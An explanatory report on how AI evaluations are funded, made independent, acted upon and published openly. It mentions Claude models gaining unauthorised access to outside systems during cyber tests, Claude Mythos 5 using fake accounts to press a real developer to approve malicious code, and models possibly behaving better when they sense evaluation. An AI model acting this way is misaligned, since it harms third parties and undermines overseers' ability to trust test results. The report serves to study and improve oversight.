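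Effects on trust, inequality and employment fall outside all seven categories because they depend on how people use a model. The best available figure for these effects is still the 2023 count, in which 5.3 percent of safety evaluations concerned systemic impact. Reuel and colleagues' scores also exclude the tests that developers run jointly with outside bodies for dangers such as biological weapons.

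### Why benchmarks are easier to fund

A research group that has written a benchmark can run it on each new model within days and publish a ranking that people will cite. A field study takes months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results are published.

The people who benefit from a field study are also rarely the ones who pay for it. Suppose a year-long trial of homework chatbots costs $1 million, and its results would save each of 1,000 school districts $10,000 by steering them away from a bad product. The districts would save $10 million in total, but no district will spend $1 million to save $10,000. Each would rather wait for another district to pay for the trial and then read the results.

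The vendor could afford the trial but gains from it only if the product does well. If vendors pay for trials and publish only the good results, the published evidence will be misleading even if every trial is run honestly. Suppose many vendors test chatbots that make no difference to exam marks, and each trial's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. About half the trials will show a gain by chance, and those gains will average about 2.4 points (0.8 × 3). A head teacher who reads only the published trials would conclude that chatbots raise marks.

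### Open Philanthropy's two calls

Charitable funders can pay for research that benefits everyone, but they have to choose what to support. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, issued two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks that test agents on realistic tasks and one for studies of what LLM systems might do in the real world.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on real-world impacts lists eight kinds of project:

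- randomised trials of whether LLM products make people more productive
- polls about who uses the products and for what
- interviews with people who put agents to work
- collections of case studies
- databases of key figures, such as revenue and users
- games in which people guess what models can do
- expert forecasts
- regular overviews of the evidence

The funder was especially interested in forecasts of the real-world impacts that would follow from given benchmark scores, a connection SaferAI later tried to make in its risk models. Most of the list is about how capable and useful the systems would be. None of the eight descriptions mentions lost skills, dependence or people who do not use the product.

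The funder closed its call on real-world impacts in May 2024 after granting $2 million, part of it for an expert forecasting panel that was presumably LEAP. It closed its benchmark call two months later, after granting $25 million. It had planned to make individual benchmark grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, so a single one could have exceeded the $2 million total for real-world impacts.

That ratio does not show how many good proposals each call attracted. However, the funder had told applicants to choose the benchmark call if their idea fitted it, and had warned that proposals for the broader call were more likely to be rejected. Trials and surveys were not eligible for the benchmark call. In February 2025 the funder opened a new call that did not include real-world impacts among its three areas, which were benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and better access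 for outside evaluators.

Open Philanthropy had a reasonable case for funding benchmarks. It wanted tests hard enough to change the minds of both sceptics and people who expected a catastrophe soon. Strong proposals would use tasks from real professions, include some that take an expert several hours, and give partial credit so that scores rise gradually. Such a benchmark can provide early warning of dangerous abilities. But it would not have predicted METR's 2025 finding that experienced developers took longer on their tasks with AI.

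Some people object that measuring AI's abilities speeds up its development. A good benchmark gives developers a target, and evidence that agents can do valuable work attracts investment. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this risk but judged that the benefits outweighed it, since policymakers need good forecasts to match safety rules to the danger.

Before launching the calls, the funder surveyed 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many organisations could each take a risky step, the most optimistic one will take it even though most of the others think it harmful. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative, although 11 had felt torn at first.

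Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still be a majority. The choice of people is a bigger weakness, because the funder drew them all from one field. One of the undecided feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to a warning. That objection has held up better than the worry about speed, because few findings lead to a visible response. The worry about speed also applies much more to benchmarks than to trials with people, because developers can train a model against an automatic score thousands of times a day, but not against an exam that pupils sit at the end of term.

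### Ways of paying

Who funds an evaluation affects who chooses the question, who can examine the system and who can withhold the results. The table shows typical arrangements, but specific contracts or laws may differ.

| Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who gets access | Who can suppress a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity | The charity, then the researchers it picks | Anyone, but only to what the public can use, unless a developer agrees to more | The researchers. The charity can also decline to renew a grant |
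| A government | Officials | Government staff and contractors, by agreement or by law | Officials, for example on security grounds |
| The developer | The developer | Evaluators it selects | The developer, unless the contract protects publication |
| Several sponsors together | The sponsors and the evaluators | The evaluators, usually to products on sale | Sponsors, for any results reserved for them |
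| The industry, through a levy or a compulsory audit | Lawmakers or a public body | Accredited auditors | Whoever controls publication under the rules |

Governments can pay for work that no company would choose. NIST's ARIA pilot is an example, although it could test only the applications that organisations chose to submit. The UK's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute has also offered grants for research on systemic safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that people connect to AI. This research comes closer to addressing third-order effects than tests of a model do.

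Developers who hire outside assessors may be looking for extra staff more than for a check on their claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "supplementation" among the functions of outside assessment, meaning that an assessor provides specialised knowledge or helps when the developer is busy. This work is useful, but readers of a safety report should know whether an outsider tested the developer's conclusion or helped to produce it.

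Pooled sponsorship addresses the problem of the 1,000 school districts. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is developing shared facilities so that organisations don't each have to build their own. Sponsors from a sector such as transport would help design realistic tasks. Thousands of people recruited online would do these tasks with commercial AI products and report what happened, including when they ignored the AI or gave up on it. The same products would also go through scripted conversations, and comparing the two sets of results would show what automated tests miss.

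Schwartz and Waters plan to publish some headline indicators and show more detailed results only to sponsors, which gives organisations a reason to pay. But the restricted results may include the finding that matters most to people outside the sponsoring firms. For example, a published average might show that an AI scheduler saves dispatchers ten minutes a day, while the restricted results show that disabled passengers wait longer. FRAME could reduce this problem by deciding before each trial which results to publish and giving sponsors no veto over them.

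A levy of 0.01 percent on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise about $6.5 million a year, based on Todd's September 2026 estimate that the company's annual revenue was about $65 billion. That is over three times what Open Philanthropy granted for studies of real-world impacts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes combining industry fees with a new federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Auditors would have less reason to please the developers they audit, because developers could not choose or drop them. The fees would be voluntary, though, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

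Compulsory audits avoid that problem, and *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* and a companion article, both from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describe a wide range of American proposals. Some would require audits of particular uses, such as hiring. Others would license private organisations to certify models, create a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

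The companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A school system could make the same mistake by requiring audits that check only whether a homework chatbot's answers are correct.

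### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who can use only the public product cannot see how a developer trains a model or the results of its own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI also published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

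One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which attackers could copy, but it makes less sense for a finding that people grow dependent on a chatbot, because nobody can exploit that finding and users would benefit from hearing it sooner.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

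NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Permission for evaluators to publicly describe the terms and limits of their work may matter more than the length of their visits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's staff have this permission. A developer could still refuse to show them something, but readers could then tell whether the evaluators had found no problem or had not been allowed to look.

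According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which mostly concern what models do and how the company controls them. Evaluators could also study second-order effects, such as whether a more flattering version of a model changes how often people return, if they had access to the developer's usage records and live comparisons between versions. Researchers outside the company can't answer such questions because they don't have this data.

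### What makes an evaluator independent

A group of evaluation organisations has proposed rules for evaluators embedded at AI companies. Its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control. The letter says AI developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations, which should be free to say where they disagree.

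These conditions don't address an evaluator's interest in being hired again. If a developer pays $200,000 for each evaluation and an evaluator hopes for five more, $1 million depends on the developer's goodwill, even though no single payment depends on a finding. The hope of keeping special access can have the same effect, even without payment. An organisation that can do useful work without such access has less to lose. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its survival.

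Critics also ask who pays the evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through billionaires' foundations and staff who move between organisations. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have similarly attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

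*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's detailed independence standard. The standard's employment check misses people who recently left a developer or have a job offer from one. Donors to an evaluator can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

These gaps should be fixed, but a tie is not evidence that anyone softened a finding. METR, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman discusses, published the unwelcome result that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The ties also don't all favour the industry. A funder worried about catastrophe may prefer alarming results. It will probably also pay for more tests of dangerous abilities than studies of pupils' algebra, and this choice of topics can shape the evidence even when every evaluator is honest.

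At a July 2026 workshop attended by experts from 19 organisations, the European Commission's AI Office proposed criteria for judging whether evaluators are independent. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on finance and management. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

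Expertise and independence can conflict, because the people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Under draft rules for enforcing the EU's AI Act, experts' independence would depend partly on their contracts and other links with a developer over the previous 12 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the criteria too narrow and weak. Someone who left a developer 13 months ago could qualify under a 12-month limit, but a five-year limit would exclude many of the most capable candidates. One compromise is to let people with recent ties to a developer give technical advice while someone without such ties decides what to publish.

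### What companies do with the findings

Even a fully independent evaluation achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, collects 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86 percent).

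The true rate of inaction could be much lower. A company counted as having acted only if it publicly documented a change, such as a new safeguard, and said that the outside finding had prompted it. Companies often fix faults quietly, and some may have had good reasons to reject a finding. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted, which is itself a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on the product.

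Governments responded visibly to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved a binding measure. Policy takes time, so more responses to the recent findings may follow.

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. In a simple version, a company would have 60 days to state publicly whether it accepts a finding and what it has changed, and the evaluator would then repeat the test. Repeating a jailbreak might take an afternoon, but if the finding is that pupils learn less with a chatbot, checking the vendor's fix would require another term-long trial, and the rules would have to specify who pays for it.

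## Publishing methods so that others can check them

An independent evaluator can still make a mistake, and other people can find it only if they can see how the evaluator reached the conclusion. Open methodology means publishing enough about an assessment for someone else to recalculate its results, repeat it with new data or dispute a particular assumption. Readers could spot the possible tenfold error in SaferAI's ransomware estimate because SaferAI had published how it made the estimate.

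A published method can still measure the wrong thing. If a vendor publishes every problem, setting and score from a test of its homework chatbot, anyone can confirm that the chatbot solves 90 percent of the problems, but the results don't show whether pupils can solve them afterwards. Published work may also go unchecked, because checking takes time and often money.

### What a reader needs

For a trial of a homework chatbot, a complete account would include the following.

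| What to publish | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model name and date, standing instructions, filters, tools | Readers can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Construct | "Over-reliance" means accepting an answer with a planted error | Two studies may use one word for different things |
| Protocol | How researchers chose schools, instructed pupils and marked exams | Nobody can repeat the trial |
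| Data | Each pupil's marks without names, or averages and spread by class | Nobody can recheck the calculation |
| Assumptions on each pathway | Pupils who skip homework don't practise elsewhere | Critics can't tell which step they disagree with |
| Uncertainty | A loss of 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9 | A rough estimate looks exact |
| Contrary results | Marks rose in two of the eight schools | Readers see only evidence that fits the conclusion |

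Without the data, readers can miss even a simple counting error. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D), based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. If one person in a survey of ten says yes, eight say no and one leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a no gives a yes rate of 10 percent, but the true rate could be 20 percent.

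METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It could examine the wording because Anthropic had shared the questions privately, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

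Evaluators should also report when a test is inconclusive. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. METR reported that the model did too well for the tasks to establish any limit. It also described mistakes the model made, such as misreading subtle instructions, and listed the other information behind its judgement that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

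### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study write down what they will measure, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the results. Before collecting data, they deposit this plan in a public registry, which records the date, so readers can compare the plan with the finished paper.

This makes it harder to report only the results that look good. Suppose a homework chatbot has no effect at all, and researchers compare pupils with and without it on 20 outcomes, such as algebra marks, attendance and confidence. If each comparison has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

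1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Researchers who publish whichever outcome appears to show an effect would therefore report a false alarm almost two times in three. If they name algebra marks as the main outcome in advance, the chance of a false alarm on that outcome is 5 percent. If all 20 outcomes are important, they can instead plan to use a stricter threshold of 0.25 percent (0.05/20) for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just below 5 percent.

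Preregistration lets readers recognise unplanned analyses, though it does not forbid them. For example, in the trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, readers can give less weight to the more favourable pooled estimate because Hong and colleagues had registered a different main outcome.

A registry also shows which studies have not been published. If vendors register 20 trials of their chatbots and publish ten, a school district can ask what happened in the other ten. But a vague plan offers little protection, since "we will examine learning" would let researchers report any learning outcome they chose. Someone also still has to compare the plan with the paper.

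Preregistration is less convincing for benchmarks, because an evaluator could run one in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. One solution is to have someone else run the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give an outside auditor a model at least a week before release and name the tests they want. The auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch. If a company wanted the auditor to use the company's tools, the auditor could also run a standard setup and report both scores. Companies might still pick tests that suit their models, so the auditor should also run a fixed set on every model.

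### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

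Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight numbered claims. The numbering helps critics say exactly which claim they reject. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some contexts.

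METR's task was to judge whether the risk really was low as of July 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk was low mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

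That reason has different implications for future models. Safeguards that keep the risk low might also work for a somewhat more capable model, but an argument based on limited ability weakens with each more capable model. A reader who saw only the shared rating of "low" would not know that METR might disagree with the same rating for the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An invented example shows why that is a serious weakness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high is

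(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

The rating has barely changed the estimate. If the methods wrongly gave a "low" rating in only 10 percent of high-risk cases, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public argument could therefore still think too well of the monitoring. Outsiders cannot check METR's opinion because the examples remain private, but they know which part of the argument to question. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company's disclosures on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. METR's finding does not show that this assumption was wrong, but it does show that some omissions made Anthropic look better.

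Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. This is reassuring about the published review, but outsiders might never hear of an unfavourable review that a developer vetoed, just as they might never hear of an unregistered trial. Announcing each review before it begins would let outsiders notice a veto.

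### Why access is not enough

METR had much more access for its next review but published less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

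Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to get useful results from outsiders' new access to AI companies. An evaluator with a desk at the company may look in the wrong place, run out of time or find something they cannot publish. Access produces evidence for the public only if the evaluator can explain what they examined and what they found. Outside evaluators also often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

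An omission can change a reader's impression even when the published statement is accurate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording would fit 1.3 as well as 1.97. If Anthropic had published the central estimate and its doubts about it, readers would have learned much more and competitors would probably have gained very little.

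METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

When evaluators can't publish all their evidence, they can state whether what they left out affected their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the kinds of private evidence METR used and marks where its conclusions depend on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides the main reason to doubt the conclusions.

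Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes before the outsider sees it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed in August, while gathering material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as severe.

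### Open tools and formats

The UK's AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. An evaluation written in Inspect specifies the test items, the procedure for putting them to a model and the scoring rule. Each run produces a log of the messages, settings and scores. Another team can run the same code and, if its result differs, compare the two logs item by item. The team can't repeat the test on a model that the developer has withdrawn or changed. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even if nothing has changed.

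NIST has released material for its ARIA pilot, which combined scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists the design document, the evaluation plan, the software for submitting applications, the data transfer agreement and slides explaining the process to participants. An organisation could use these to run similar tests on its own chatbot. It would also need the 508 labelled dialogues to recheck the pilot's scores, because checking an annotator's judgement requires reading the same conversation.

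The workbook that Wisakanto and colleagues offer on their project's website makes a chain of reasoning easier to follow. For each risk, assessors record the evidence, their assumptions, and the bands they chose for likelihood and severity, and the tool combines the results into a report card. Suppose two teams assess the same chatbot and one places a risk two levels higher. By comparing workbooks, they might find that they disagree only about whether teachers will notice missing topics in quizzes. To find out which team is right, they would then need to measure how often teachers notice.

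Shared reporting formats make results from different evaluators easier to compare. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has developed a format called Every Eval Ever, which records who ran a test, on which model, with which settings and with what result. Settings such as the number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem in one attempt, and an evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Both scores are correct, but they should not be compared as if they came from the same test. A shared format shows the difference only if evaluators fill in the relevant fields.

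Publishing material lets critics use it in ways its authors did not plan. METR acknowledges that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, its collection of software tasks, or about 34 percent, have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. It is unclear how many of these, if any, are among the 97 tasks in METR's benchmark of the length of tasks AI can complete. For Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic used METR's public code repository to confirm 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the benchmark, then compared them with METR's ratings of how likely each group was to have leaked.

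### The costs of openness

The same example shows that publishing solutions makes a test less useful for evaluating later models. Each of the main drawbacks of openness has a partial remedy.

| Cost | Partial remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items inflate scores | Publish some items and hold the rest back | Outsiders can't check the hidden items for errors |
| Developers train models to the test | Publish the protocol without the items, and write new items each round | New items may be easier or harder than the old ones |
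| Details help attackers | Release them in stages, first to those who can fix the problem | Someone has to decide who gets them, and when |
| Data reveal participants or users | Let approved researchers analyse the data in a secure facility | Fewer people can check the work |
| Data reveal commercial secrets | Let an independent reviewer see everything and describe what is missing | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

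Held-out items can also show whether the public ones have leaked. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 200 algebra problems, publishing 100 and keeping 100 secret. A year later, a chatbot solves 90 percent of the public problems and 75 percent of the secret ones. The 95 percent interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The random split also makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, so the most plausible cause is that the public problems leaked or the chatbot was trained on them.

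Keeping test questions secret is difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send each question there. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that developers need protection for their models and evaluators need it for their held-out test sets. Contracts can forbid a developer to store or train on the questions, but an evaluator usually can't verify that the developer has complied. For important tests, it is safer to assume that questions are no longer secret after one use.

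Staged release of dangerous findings works best when someone can fix the problem. An evaluator who discovers a jailbreak can give the developer the full method, tell the public how long it took to find, and publish the method after the fix. If a model gives useful advice about making a pathogen, there may never be a safe time to publish the details. The evaluator can still publish the number of questions, the scoring procedure, the graders' qualifications and how often they agreed, without revealing any question or answer.

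Removing names does not always protect people's privacy. If a school has only one fourteen-year-old born in Peru, a table of marks by age and country of birth shows that pupil's marks. In a secure facility, researchers can run their analysis on the full records and take away only results that cover, say, at least ten pupils. They can also publish their code, so another approved team can rerun it on the same records.

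Evaluators who can't publish everything can still show most of their reasoning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis, so they have to trust that METR did it correctly.

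Governments also keep their methods secret. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that almost nobody knows what is in the American framework for deciding which advanced models companies may release. After the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus says reveal the framework only "very partly". Some test questions may need to stay secret, but it is harder to justify hiding which risks the tests cover or what result would block a release. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

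### Disputed assumptions and missing data

Openness helps most when people agree on the observations but explain them differently. In one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

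XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. These explanations lead to very different predictions about how the models will behave in ordinary use.

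Because both investigations are public, other researchers can try to distinguish between the two explanations by running the same scenarios with more and fewer signs that the situation is a test. If the newer models behave much worse when the signs are removed, awareness of the test probably explains some of the improvement. If they behave equally well, that is evidence for better training, although the models may have noticed signs that the researchers overlooked.

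Openness helps least when nobody has collected the relevant data. Even if Anthropic published every detail of how it classified Claude conversations, outsiders still wouldn't know what users did after closing the chat. A vendor could release all the code for its homework chatbot without showing whether pupils will remember the algebra two years later. Cotra makes a similar point about the risk of people losing control of AI. She thinks companies' claims are mostly too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

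Regulators who demand strong evidence before acting can make such gaps worse, because a company that never studies a harm will have no evidence of it to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof can lead regulators to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries benefited from similar demands. The paper recommends that regulators first help people identify and study the risks. For homework chatbots, an education ministry could start by requiring a sample of schools to give the same algebra exam every year, with no AI allowed.
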